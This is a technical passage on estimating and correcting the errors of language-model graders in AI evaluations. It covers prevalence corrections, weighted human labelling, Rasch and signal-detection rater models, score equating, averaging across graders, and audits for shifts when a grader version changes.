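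In the team's simulation, standard corrections became more biased as the mix of inputs changed, while the multicalibrated estimate's bias stayed near zero. The method also substantially reduced bias in estimates of employment across American states and in a language model's classification of political texts from four countries. It requires labelled data that cover the features on which the populations differ. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies the same idea to graders that choose between two answers, and reports smaller biases and better performance on five benchmarks.

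*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), a paper on measuring the prevalence of content on an online platform, found that one pooled calibration worked well across countries and parts of the product. According to the paper, it would probably work less well across subjects, because images with the same score may be AI-generated more often in the art category than in home decor.

Multicalibration and the Rogan-Gladen correction protect against different changes. Multicalibration assumes that an output with a given score and given features is equally likely to be a true case in every test. This can be false if a new model misbehaves more often on the same kind of prompt, just as precision changed in the earlier example. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows the true rate to change but assumes that the grader's error rates stay constant. A new model can break both assumptions at once, so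 both methods still require labeling some of its outputs.

### Finding rare cases with fewer labels

Labelling a larger share of the flagged outputs, as in the 600-label example, can help more than using a better formula. Suppose the example grader reads 10,000 outputs and flags 474, of which 180 are true cases. It misses another 20 true cases among the 9,526 outputs it doesn't flag. If people label all 474 flagged outputs and a random 526 of the others, they would expect to find about one of the missed cases.

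The flagged cases now contribute exactly 1.8 percentage points to the estimate, and only the missed cases are uncertain. If people find one missed case, the estimate for these 10,000 outputs is 2.0 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 1.8 to 2.8. This interval is about 40 percent narrower than the one from 1,000 labels chosen at random, and the sample contains nine times as many true cases.

On Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues use a more flexible version to choose which content their language model labels each day. Existing safety models give each item a risk score, and its chance of selection rises with both that score and its number of views:

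weight = views^ν × (risk^γ + ε)

The settings ν and γ control how much an item's views and risk affect its chance of selection. The small constant ε gives even an item with almost no apparent risk some chance of selection. When estimating the rate, the team divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection, so a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Over a year, this sampling method increased the share of violations in the samples by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy.

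The sampling does not correct the language model's own errors. Dobi and colleagues describe the Rogan-Gladen correction as an optional last step, but they prefer to publish the uncorrected figure and monitor the error rates by having people regularly check a random part of the daily sample. Leaving the figure uncorrected is defensible for tracking trends while the error rates stay stable, but any rate shift remains in the published figure.

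A safety tester can use the same weighting to decide which transcripts people should read, but very small selection probabilities are risky. In the 10,000-output example, each labelled unflagged output represents 18 others, so finding one more missed case raises the estimate by almost 0.2 points. If each represented 500, finding one more would raise the estimate by 5 points.

Testers who run many small tests may be able to share information across the tests. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) extends prediction-powered inference to many related tasks that each have only a handful of human labels.

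### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on whether people can label outputs from the test itself. If they can, the estimate should be based on those labels, and the grader's flags can add precision. The first row of the table that fits the situation gives the method.

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| People can label the whole test | Human labels alone |
| The behaviour is rare, and people can label some of the test | Label all or most of the flagged outputs and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results |
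| People have labelled a random sample of a large test, and the grader's flags agree reasonably well with the labels | PPI++ |
| The random sample has only a few dozen labels, or the grader is close to guessing | Human labels alone, with a wide interval |
| No labels from this test, but good error rates from very similar outputs | Rogan-Gladen, with an interval that includes the uncertainty about the error rates |
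| No labels from this test, and error rates only from different models or material | No corrected rate |

The correlation between the flags and the human labels determines how much PPI++ can narrow the interval. In a very large test, PPI++ multiplies the interval's width by √(1 − correlation²). A correlation of 0.3 makes the interval only 5 percent narrower, which is hardly worth the extra complexity, while the example grader's correlation of 0.57 makes it 18 percent narrower.

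Comparing models requires labeled outputs from each one, preferably for the same prompts. If a tester can get labels for only a few models, the resulting correction should not be applied to the others without evidence that the grader's error rates are similar for all of them.

When the false-flag rate is too uncertain for a corrected estimate, a tester can still report an upper limit. The grader flags at least its sensitivity times the true rate, so

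true rate ≤ flagged rate / sensitivity

For the example grader, the limit is 4.74 / 0.90, or 5.3 percent. Calculating it doesn't require an estimate of specificity, but it requires a sensitivity that holds for the model under test. Sampling error in the flagged rate also makes the limit uncertain. If the sensitivity might be as low as 0.50, the limit rises to 9.5 percent.

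## Correcting numeric scores with methods built for human raters

Correcting numeric scores takes more than correcting a flagged rate, because a grader can be harsh, compress its scores, or both. Examination boards have dealt with the same problem for decades, because a pupil's mark should not depend on who read the essay. They use statistical models to estimate each marker's habits and mappings to convert one marker's scores into another's.

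### The many-facet Rasch model

In 1989 the psychometrician John Linacre published the many-facet Rasch model, which extends a test-scoring model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives the odds that a rater chooses the higher of two neighbouring scores. For a safety grader,

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *ρ* − *τ*ₖ

- *P*ₖ and *P*ₖ₋₁ are the probabilities that the grader gives a transcript the score *k* or the score just below it.
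- *θ* is the true severity of the transcript.
- *δ* is higher for dimensions on which high scores are harder to get.
- *ρ* is the grader's reluctance to give high scores. On an essay scale, a high *ρ* means harshness. On a safety scale, where high scores are bad, a harsh grader has a low *ρ*.
- *τ*ₖ is the threshold between the two scores.

Suppose *θ* − *δ* is 2 and the threshold between 6 and 7 is 1.5. For a grader with *ρ* = 0, the log-odds of a 7 over a 6 are 0.5, so a 7 is 1.6 times as likely as a 6. For a more lenient grader with *ρ* = −1, a 7 is 4.5 times as likely as a 6.

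When two graders score the same transcript on the same dimension, only *ρ* differs, so the difference in their log-odds measures only their relative harshness. Suppose grader A reads only model X's transcripts and averages 3, while grader B reads only model Y's and averages 4. Model Y may be worse, or B may be harsher. If B also scores 50 of A's transcripts and averages 4 where A averaged 3, harshness explains the whole gap. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, stress that the statistical model needs this overlap between raters.

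Having graders score the same items shows only how harsh they are relative to one another. To measure their harshness relative to people, a tester can add the human scores as another rater and fix that rater's *ρ* at zero, as Sunkavalli did in *LLM Judges as Raters*.

A single harshness term can't represent compression. All graders share the same thresholds in this formula, so changing *ρ* slides the curve of average scores sideways without making it flatter. Compression raises the scores of mild transcripts and lowers those of severe ones, which no value of *ρ* can do. A compressed grader's estimated harshness therefore depends on which transcripts are more common. Most transcripts in the 1,000-transcript example are mild, so the grader with a slope of 0.6 looks 1.37 points too harsh. Subtracting 1.37 from every score restores the true mean of 2.08. It also lowers the share scoring 7 or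 more from 3 percent to zero, although the true share is 7 percent.

### Thresholds and slopes for each grader

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use a version of the model in which each rater has separate thresholds. A rater who shows central tendency, or avoidance of the ends of the scale, gives a 1 only to very mild cases and a 10 only to very severe ones, so their thresholds are far apart. The standard deviation of the thresholds therefore measures central tendency. If the thresholds are evenly spaced, doubling the spacing halves the rate at which the average score rises with severity, at least away from the ends of the scale, so a grader with a slope of 0.6 has thresholds 1.67 times as far apart as the reference's.

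Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out that the standard model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent. Generalized versions relax this by multiplying the right-hand side by a slope *φ*, which can differ between raters:

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *φ* × (*θ* − *δ* − *ρ* − *τ*ₖ)

The slope *φ* is different from the compression slope *b*. When thresholds are evenly spaced, a grader with a low *φ* gives more scattered scores, but their average stays about the same except near the ends of the scale, where errors can only go inwards. A low *φ* is therefore a sign of noise, whereas compression shows up as widely spaced thresholds.

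Estimating separate thresholds requires a lot of data. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* that a grader that gives only 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale provides data for only two of the four thresholds. In a safety test where nearly everything scores 1 or 2, the upper thresholds would be estimated from a handful of transcripts.

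Signal-detection models, which come from the study of perception, describe the same habits differently. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) describes a family of rater models in which each piece of work has a true category that the rater perceives imperfectly. In signal-detection form,

probability of a score of *k* or lower = *F*(*c*ₖ − *a* × true category)

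Here *F* is a cumulative normal or logistic curve, *a* measures how well the rater can tell the categories apart, and each *c*ₖ is a criterion, the point at which the rater moves to the next score. A harsh safety grader has low criteria throughout, and a compressed grader has outer criteria that are far apart.

A grader that gives verdicts has one criterion. The earlier example grader, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, separates cases from non-cases by 3.2 standard deviations if both follow normal curves of equal width. Raising its criterion by half a standard deviation lowers sensitivity to 0.78 and increases specificity to 0.991. At a true rate of 2 percent, the flagged rate falls from 4.7 to 2.4 percent, although the grader's ability to tell cases from non-cases hasn't changed. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies this framework to language models and lets the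 two curves differ in width.

### What the models found in language-model graders

The most informative application is Sachdeva and Boudol's study of hate speech ratings. They took the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question from a scale built from the ratings of 11,143 human annotators, then estimated the harshness of nine language models on that scale. All nine judged comments hateful more readily than the median annotator did. Across a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be less harsh (a correlation of 0.52).

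A single harshness value per grader did not capture how harshness varied by question. Sachdeva and Boudol added a separate adjustment for each of the 90 pairings of a grader with one of ten questions, and 30 were statistically significant. The graders were harsher than their overall level when judging whether a comment was hate speech, and generally less harsh when judging whether it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. A tester who measured harshness on a mild question and used it to correct scores on an extreme one could therefore overcorrect.

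On the three extreme questions, the thresholds were also out of order. Some middle answers were never the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness, so these questions effectively had fewer than five levels. The graders still agreed closely with one another, so agreement statistics alone would not have revealed the problem. The usual remedy is to merge neighbouring levels.

Choi and colleagues fitted separate thresholds and slopes for four versions of each prompt: the original, and versions with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. They measured the spread in quality among outputs that received the same score. For GPT-4o's scores of summaries, this spread typically varied between versions by 5 or 6 percent on three of four dimensions and by 29 percent on the fourth. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores of images, it varied by at least 100 percent on all six scales. A correction fitted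 to one wording may therefore fail after a trivial edit to the prompt.

The evidence from essay grading is thinner. *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) compared ten models, most of them now old, on 120 Chinese essays by 30 students, and its results favoured GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*, Jiao warns that the sample is too small to rank the models. A Rasch analysis in *Judging the Judges* found a language model about as harsh overall as a human expert, so models aren't always harsher than human raters.

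Jiao and colleagues also explain the infit statistic, a common check for central tendency. It compares the variation in a rater's scores with what the measurement model predicts and should be close to 1. Values below about 0.7 suggest that the rater fails to separate strong work from weak. In Sunkavalli's audit, infit ranged from 0.11 to 0.78. Sunkavalli attributes this to the five part-scores for each essay moving together, as they would under a halo effect, rather than to severe compression. A tester who sees a low infit should therefore check the slope against human scores before stretching the grader's scores.

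A tester may not need a Rasch model for the graders. Every grader in Sunkavalli's audit scored every Portuguese essay, and simple averages ranked the graders by harshness in the same order as the model did. The whole project's 110,571 calls cost about $460. The model is more useful for reference labels produced by people, who can't read everything. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used it to adjust 15 people's ratings of summaries from 19 sources, and the adjusted scores ranked the sources differently from the raw averages. But they fitted the model to each source separately after a joint version failed, so the adjusted scores may not share a common scale.

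### Where the variation comes from

Generalizability theory divides the variation in scores among its sources and predicts which sources will shrink if a tester adds graders or repeats calls. Sunkavalli applied it to the 977 Portuguese essays, each scored three times by 12 graders.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | Shrinks with repeated calls? | Shrinks with more graders? |
|---|---|---|---|
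| Essay | 56.7% | – | – |
| Essay topic | 3.5% | – | – |
| Grader (overall harshness) | 16.7% | No | Yes |
| Grader by essay | 14.3% | No | Yes |
| Grader by topic | 1.0% | No | Yes |
| Repetition | 7.8% | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows show differences between the essays, which the scores are supposed to reflect. "Grader by essay" is the disagreement about particular essays that remains after allowing for each grader's harshness.

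Repeating a call can reduce only the value in the last row. The table below uses Sunkavalli's variances to estimate how many points, on the 1,000-point scale, an essay's score would typically differ from the average score given by a large pool of similar graders.

| Calls per essay | One grader, repeated | Different graders, one call each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 98 |
| 3 | 92 | 57 |
| 10 | 89 | 31 |

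Repeated calls help even less when a tester publishes an average over many outputs. If one grader chosen at random scores all 977 essays, the disagreements about individual essays and the variation between runs nearly cancel out, but the grader's harshness would still typically leave the average about 64 points from the pool's average.

Much of the repetition variance was also avoidable. Sunkavalli ran the graders at a temperature of 0.7 and found that this setting caused between 38 and 100 percent of that variance, depending on the grader. The shares of variance would be different in a safety test where most transcripts deserve a 1. The transcripts would vary little, so differences between graders could make up much more of the total variance.

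On average, the pool of 12 graders scored the essays 88 points below the human marks, and adding more graders like them would not remove that gap.

### Mapping scores onto the human scale

Equating replaces each of a grader's scores with the equivalent score on another rater's scale. Testers estimate the mapping from anchor outputs that people have also scored. A mean offset adds the same number to every score so that the averages match. Linear equating also stretches or shrinks the scores so that their standard deviations match:

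corrected score = human mean + (human SD / grader SD) × (score − grader mean)

Equipercentile equating matches scores that have the same percentile rank. If 93 percent of the grader's scores fall below 6 and 93 percent of the human scores fall below 7, a 6 becomes a 7. This can correct a curved relationship between the two sets of scores, but it needs enough anchors at every score level.

Sunkavalli tested three mappings on the Portuguese essays, estimating each from up to 100 anchors, applying it to 400 other essays, and repeating the process 200 times. The error column shows the average across graders. The last two columns show results for Amazon's Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap graders, with a pass mark of 600.

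| Mapping, 100 anchors | Typical error (points) | Should pass, but fail | Should fail, but pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

A mean offset from only 10 anchors achieves most of the gain, cutting the error to 167. The difference between the offset and the linear mapping is too small to establish with this many anchors. With either, 26 percent of all essays still end up on the wrong side of the pass mark. The human marks may be wrong for some of these essays, because each had only one set. But a grader whose scores correlate with the human marks at 0.47, as Nova Lite's do, will misplace many essays however its scores are rescaled.

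Sunkavalli blames overfitting for the poor result of the equipercentile mapping. The study's other figures suggest a simpler explanation. Once the averages match, a mapping that also gives the grader's scores the same spread as the human marks has a typical error of

human SD × √(2 × (1 − correlation))

The human standard deviation was about 180 points and the average correlation was about 0.52, which gives an error of 177 points even with unlimited anchors. A least-squares line, which predicts the human mark from the grader's score, has an error of

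human SD × √(1 − correlation²)

or 154 points. Both results match the trial almost exactly. The trial's "linear" mapping therefore appears to have been a least-squares line, because textbook linear equating, which matches the spread, would also have had an error of about 177.

The mapping with the larger error can be the better one for reporting the share of essays that pass. With the equipercentile mapping, Nova Lite wrongly fails 14 percent of essays and wrongly passes another 14 percent, so the errors cancel out and the reported share is correct. The other two mappings overstate it by 6 percentage points. A least-squares line leaves too few scores at the extremes because of the shrinkage described earlier.

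### Undoing compression

When the slope *b* and the harshness *a* are known, a tester can reverse the compression directly:

corrected score = 5.5 + (score − 5.5 − *a*) / *b*

In the 1,000-transcript example, *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.6, so a compressed score of 6.4 becomes 7. The correction restores both the true mean and the true share scoring 7 or more.

The correction also stretches the noise in real scores. Dividing by 0.6 multiplies the noise's standard deviation by 1.67 and its variance by 2.8. Suppose the compressed scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.6, which becomes 1.0 after stretching. The mean is still correct on average, but half of the 40 transcripts that deserve exactly a 7 now score below 7, and the share scoring 7 or more is 4.8 percent instead of 7 percent.

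Some harmless transcripts also get corrected scores below 1. A tester who reports a mean should leave these scores as they are, because raising them to 1 would keep the upward errors and discard the downward ones, lifting the mean from 2.08 to 2.36.

If the grader rounds to whole numbers, the transcripts that deserve a 7 get a 6, which the correction stretches to only 6.3. The corrected mean, 2.27, is fairly close to the true mean, but the share scoring 7 or more stays at 3 percent. The lower cut-off of 6 described earlier still gives the right share.

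The slope is also uncertain. The earlier example with 100 evenly spread anchors had a margin of error of 0.1, so the true slope could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, and the corrected mean anywhere from 1.4 to 2.6. The range is so wide because most transcripts lie far from the midpoint, where a small change in slope moves scores the most. Including many mild transcripts among the anchors makes the fitted line more precise where most of the test's scores are, but estimating the slope still requires severe ones.

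The best mapping depends on what the tester wants to report. The next table assumes true severities with a standard deviation of 2, a grader with a slope of 0.6, and random errors with a standard deviation of 1.5. All four corrections first match the average on the anchor set, and the second column shows how much each then stretches the scores. The last column also assumes that the grader scores both models the same way.

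| Correction | Stretch | Typical error per transcript | SD of corrected scores | A true 1-point gap between models appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean offset only | 1.00 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 0.60 |
| Least-squares line | 0.65 | 1.56 | 1.25 | 0.39 |
| Match the human spread | 1.04 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 0.62 |
| Divide by the slope | 1.67 | 2.50 | 3.20 | 1.00 |

Dividing by the slope gives the least accurate individual scores, but it is the only one of the three methods that gives the correct difference between models. The least-squares line gives the most accurate individual scores but removes more than half of that difference. Matching the spread gives roughly the right share of transcripts above a cut-off when the transcripts resemble the anchors, but it understates the change when a new model behaves worse.

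### Averaging over graders

Apollo Research found that averaging scores from different models consistently worked better than averaging several runs of one model. The advantage was clearest in how close the scores came to the reference. Averaging repeated runs cancels a grader's random variation but not its bias, whereas averaging different graders also partly offsets their biases. The best single grader, GPT-5.5, had an average error of 0.90 points. The best pair, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had an average error of 0.85, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced the error to 0.82. Each of the best combinations included models from more than one developer.

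These gains are upper bounds, because Apollo Research chose the combinations using the same transcripts it used to measure them. Several models also produced the reference scores, so an average of several models may resemble the reference for reasons other than accuracy.

The gain is small because graders make many of the same errors. If the errors of *k* graders have equal variance and an average correlation of *r*, averaging them reduces the error variance only as much as this number of independent graders would:

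effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The errors of graders within the Claude family correlated at up to 0.78. At that correlation, two graders are equivalent to 1.12 independent ones, and adding more graders cannot raise that figure above 1/0.78, or 1.28.

Combining models from different developers helps, but it doesn't make their errors independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority of 100 human labels as the reference. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. On the main dataset, the majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. It would have been right about 94 percent of the time if the errors had been independent, and more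 elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of that gap. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight graders provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Differences were statistically significant in 79 percent of trials when every vote counted as independent evidence, compared with 52 percent when each pair of answers counted once.

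Averaging several models' scores can be worse than using one good grader. In the essay study by Jiao and colleagues, the average of all ten models agreed with a human rater better than the best single model did in only one of eight comparisons of overall scores. The comparison favours the single model, because the best model was chosen after the results were known and differed between essay tasks, but weak graders can still make an average less accurate.

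Taking the majority of repeated runs can make yes-or-no verdicts less accurate. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that the majority gives the right answer only if the grader is right more often than not, both when the correct verdict is yes and when it is no. The smallest model in that paper accepted 79 percent of wrong answers, so a majority of its runs would usually accept them too.

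Averaging several graders' scores doesn't remove harshness they all share, and the correlation *r* doesn't show it. The averaged scores need human anchors just as a single grader's scores do.

### Matching the correction to the error

| Error | Correction | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Equal harshness at every level | Mean offset | 30 to 100 anchors from the same kind of material |
| Compression, when reporting a mean or comparing models | Divide by the slope | Anchors across the whole scale, some with two human scores |
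| Compression, when reporting a share above a cut-off | Lower the cut-off, or use equipercentile equating | Many anchors near the cut-off, in the same mix as the test |
| Harshness that differs between dimensions or kinds of material | A separate offset for each | Anchors from each |
| Variation between runs | Temperature of zero, or repeated calls | No human scores |
| One grader's idiosyncratic judgements | Average over graders from different developers | Anchors for the average |
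| Human raters who differ in harshness | Many-facet Rasch model | Overlap between the raters |

None of the mappings can correct the order of transcripts, separate tied scores or recover failures that the grader overlooked. They also reproduce any mistake that the human raters share, because the human scores are their target.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, examined the errors that remain after a Rasch model adjusts for raters' harshness. They fitted one model to human ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to ratings by 17 small open-weight graders, then measured how far each summary's ratings differed from the model's predictions. The quality estimates for expert raters and for the seven largest graders had a rank correlation of 0.69, but the sizes of the remaining errors had a rank correlation of only 0.09.

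The graders were therefore erratic mostly on different summaries than people were. The graders had particular trouble judging whether a summary was factually consistent with its article, while people had more trouble with coherence. Cong and colleagues could partly predict from the text which summaries would be easy for people but hard for graders, and they suggest sending those to a person or a stronger grader.

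## Telling a changed grader from a changed model

Suppose a tester reports a flagged rate of 4.7 percent for one model and 7.4 percent for its successor, but changed graders between the two reports. The new model may misbehave more often, the new grader may flag more harmless outputs, or both. The tester can't tell which from the two rates alone.

In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanies the model, and again in the card's August update, OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from outside the card's table are generally not comparable with those in it. The table lists earlier models beside the new one, which helps readers compare models within a single card. Comparing the same old model across two cards is harder, because the figures come from the latest version of each model, and that version may also have changed between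 cards.

The categories can also change. In the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI merged "harassment" and "hate" into one evaluation and renamed "violence" as "gore" without changing the test. Anyone matching rows by name would compare two different versions of "hate" and think the violence test had disappeared.

### Rescoring old transcripts

The most direct check is to run the new grader on the old model's saved transcripts. Suppose the true rate is 2 percent for the old model and 4 percent for the new one. As in earlier examples, the old grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. The new grader has the same sensitivity but a specificity of 0.96. The table shows the flagged rates.

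| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model's transcripts** | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| **New model's transcripts** | 6.5% | 7.4% |

The published rate rose by 2.7 points. Changing the grader accounts for 1.0 point, because the new grader flags 5.7 percent of the old transcripts and the old grader flagged 4.7 percent. The other 1.7 points are the difference between the models under the new grader. If the old grader is still available, the tester can also run it on the new transcripts. The gap between the graders should be about the same for both models. If it isn't, at least one grader treats the two models differently, and no single adjustment will make the old figures comparable.

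This check requires no human labels, so a tester can run it on many transcripts. Suppose 3 percent of transcripts gain a flag under the new grader and 2 percent lose one. With 1,000 transcripts, the net rise of 1 percentage point has a margin of error of 1.4 points. The tester would need about 3,900 transcripts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. Without labels, though, the check can't show which grader is closer to the truth.

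Some verdicts would change even with the same grader, as they did for Weng and colleagues. The tester should therefore run at least one grader twice to see how much of the disagreement is ordinary variation.

Testing programmes for schoolchildren do much the same with human scorers. NAEP, the National Assessment of Educational Progress in the United States, gives current scorers a pool of answers from an earlier assessment and compares the new scores with the original ones. A second person scores 5 to 25 percent of the current answers to measure how much scorers disagree within a single year. NCES, the federal statistics agency that runs the programme, expects agreement across years to be within 8 percent of the earlier agreement between scorers on questions worth two or three points, and within 10 percent on those worth four to six.

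Scorers must qualify on answers from previous years before they start, according to NAEP. NCES's *t statistics* explains that agreement can be high even when scores shift slightly in one direction, so the programme also calculates a test statistic for each rescored question. If scoring has changed too much, a testing programme can treat the question as new or drop it from the comparison.

*Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) shows that the choice of responses to rescore can distort both the agreement rate and the test statistic. Reweighting the results gives each statistic the right expected value, but the usual significance thresholds may still be wrong. In the example above, a tester who rescored only the transcripts that the old grader had flagged would see many lose their flags and none gain one, so the new grader would look much more lenient even though it is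 harsher.

### How far a new version moves the scores

Human scorers seem to drift only slightly. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, a scoring company's summary of research, reports a cumulative effect of less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. Scorers became harsher on some question types and more lenient on others, and these shifts partly cancelled out in pupils' total scores.

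Replacing a language model with a newer version can have a much larger effect. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of versions on the 977 Portuguese essays described earlier, which are graded on a 1,000-point scale. A positive shift means the newer version was more lenient.

| Change of grader | Shift in average score | Correlation with human marks | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
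| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

All five shifts were too large to be due to chance, and they went in both directions, even between successive versions of Claude Sonnet. Correlation alone would have made Sonnet 4.6 look like a slight improvement. Sunkavalli had predicted that weighted kappa would also stay the same when harshness changed, but it changed in four of the five cases, so it can at least show that something is different.

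If a school had graded with Sonnet 4.5 one year and 4.6 the next, its pupils' average would have appeared to fall by 133 points, or about three quarters of a standard deviation. Re-estimating the new version's harshness from 100 human-scored essays removed this false decline on average. In individual trials, the correction was usually within 13 points of the right value.

Detecting a change can take fewer essays than correcting it. When both versions scored the same 20 essays, a paired t-test had at least an 86 percent chance of detecting four of the five shifts. The 19-point shift between versions of Opus took about 100 essays to detect. These tests don't need human scores, because they compare the two versions with each other.

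All the graders ran on one cloud platform, so the platform's software, not the model, may have caused part of each shift. Sunkavalli had every grader score the same 12 essays at a temperature of zero at intervals during the study, to catch unannounced changes. The checks showed that the provider had withdrawn access to Claude Sonnet 4.

A newer version isn't necessarily more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested Qwen3 graders of four sizes and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four sets of human judgements. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size raised accuracy from 46 to 62 percent on one set and raised it by less on another. No other step produced a significant gain after correction for multiple comparisons, and no MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points.

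The software around the grader can also change a result. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues had pairs of graders debate their verdicts, and the graders' measured accuracy rose by up to 32 points between the first round and the last. But when the software couldn't read a first-round reply, it recorded the verdict as "A". The team had not saved the raw replies, so it could not tell how much of the improvement came from the debate and how much from unreadable first-round replies.

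### Moved, reordered or collapsed

An average shift is easy to correct only if the new version still ranks outputs in the same way. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Guijia Zhang and Harry Yang separate three kinds of change, using a simple model of how a grader produces a score:

score = *g*(*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*)

The *z* values are the grader's assessments of separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights *w* determine how much each criterion counts, *b* is an offset, and *g* is a rising curve that converts the total into a score.

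- If only *b* changes, the scale's origin has moved. The grader is harsher or more lenient but keeps the same order, so a tester can calibrate the old scores to the new scale.
- If the weights change relative to one another, some outputs swap places. Two outputs with the same old score may deserve different new ones, so no conversion formula will work, and the tester has to rescore the old outputs.
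- If *g* becomes nearly flat, the scores lose resolution. Different outputs get the same score, and the tester should withhold the new grader from use.

Zhang and Yang had successive versions of three open-weight models score research proposals adapted from machine-learning conference submissions. Human reviewers had already scored these proposals and identified their flaws. The anchor set contained 48 proposals, including 12 sound ones and 12 flawed ones, and a wider pool contained 220 to 300 more. The table gives shifts measured in standard deviations, and a positive shift means the newer version is harsher.

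| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on the anchors | −0.31 | +0.30 | −0.65 |
| Shift on the wider pool | −0.33 | +0.11 | −0.45 |
| Gap between sound and flawed anchors | 1.88 to 3.17 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.73 to 0.24 |

The main change in Qwen's scale was a shift in its zero point. A linear conversion calibrated on 40 or more proposals from the wider pool typically removed about three quarters of the average shift, but it explained less than 8 percent of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. Calibration can therefore make Qwen's average scores comparable even when its scores for individual proposals are not interchangeable.

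Gemma's average on the wider pool hardly changed, but Gemma 4 scored the weakest third of proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 had, and the strongest third 0.43 higher. We would expect this pattern when a grader that compresses its scores is replaced by one that compresses them less, and Gemma 3 had put all the anchors within two points of each other. Zhang and Yang classify the change as a reordering. A tester can't stretch Gemma 3's scores to match Gemma 4's, because Gemma 3 gave similar scores to proposals that Gemma 4 scored differently. The reordering was probably an improvement, since Gemma 4's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five graders.

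Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals in the pool the same score. Its justifications were still specific to each proposal, so a tester who spot-checked them would have found nothing wrong. When asked only to list defects, the model found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones.

The failure depended on both the prompt and the material. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised the standard deviation of the scores from 0.31 to 0.53, still below the old version's 0.94. On 48 pieces of code, the same Mistral version used the scale normally but was much more lenient than its predecessor. Qwen's shift almost disappeared on code. Auditing a grader on one kind of material may therefore reveal little about how it grades another.

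Zhang and Yang tested whether the gap between versions arose because the newer ones knew more about the research. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal. The facts had almost no effect on the gap, and irrelevant facts in the same format changed it at least as much.

### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls, in which both versions score the anchors several times. The audit covers three questions in order.

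1. Does the new version give more than half of the anchors the same score, or separate sound from flawed ones by less than 0.30 standard deviations? If so, do not deploy it.
2. Do the two versions' rankings agree less than two runs of either version do? If so, rescore the old outputs or keep the old grader.
3. Do the versions disagree on more than 10 percent of pass/fail decisions? If so, calibrate on the anchors.

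Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing some of the data, then tried them on two new pairs of models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations harsher than GPT-5.4, and the two disagreed on 12.5 percent of anchor decisions. DeepSeek's larger v4 model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its smaller one, and they disagreed on 16.7 percent. The audit recommended calibration in both cases. For the GPT pair, calibration reduced disagreement on the wider pool from 33 to 19 percent.

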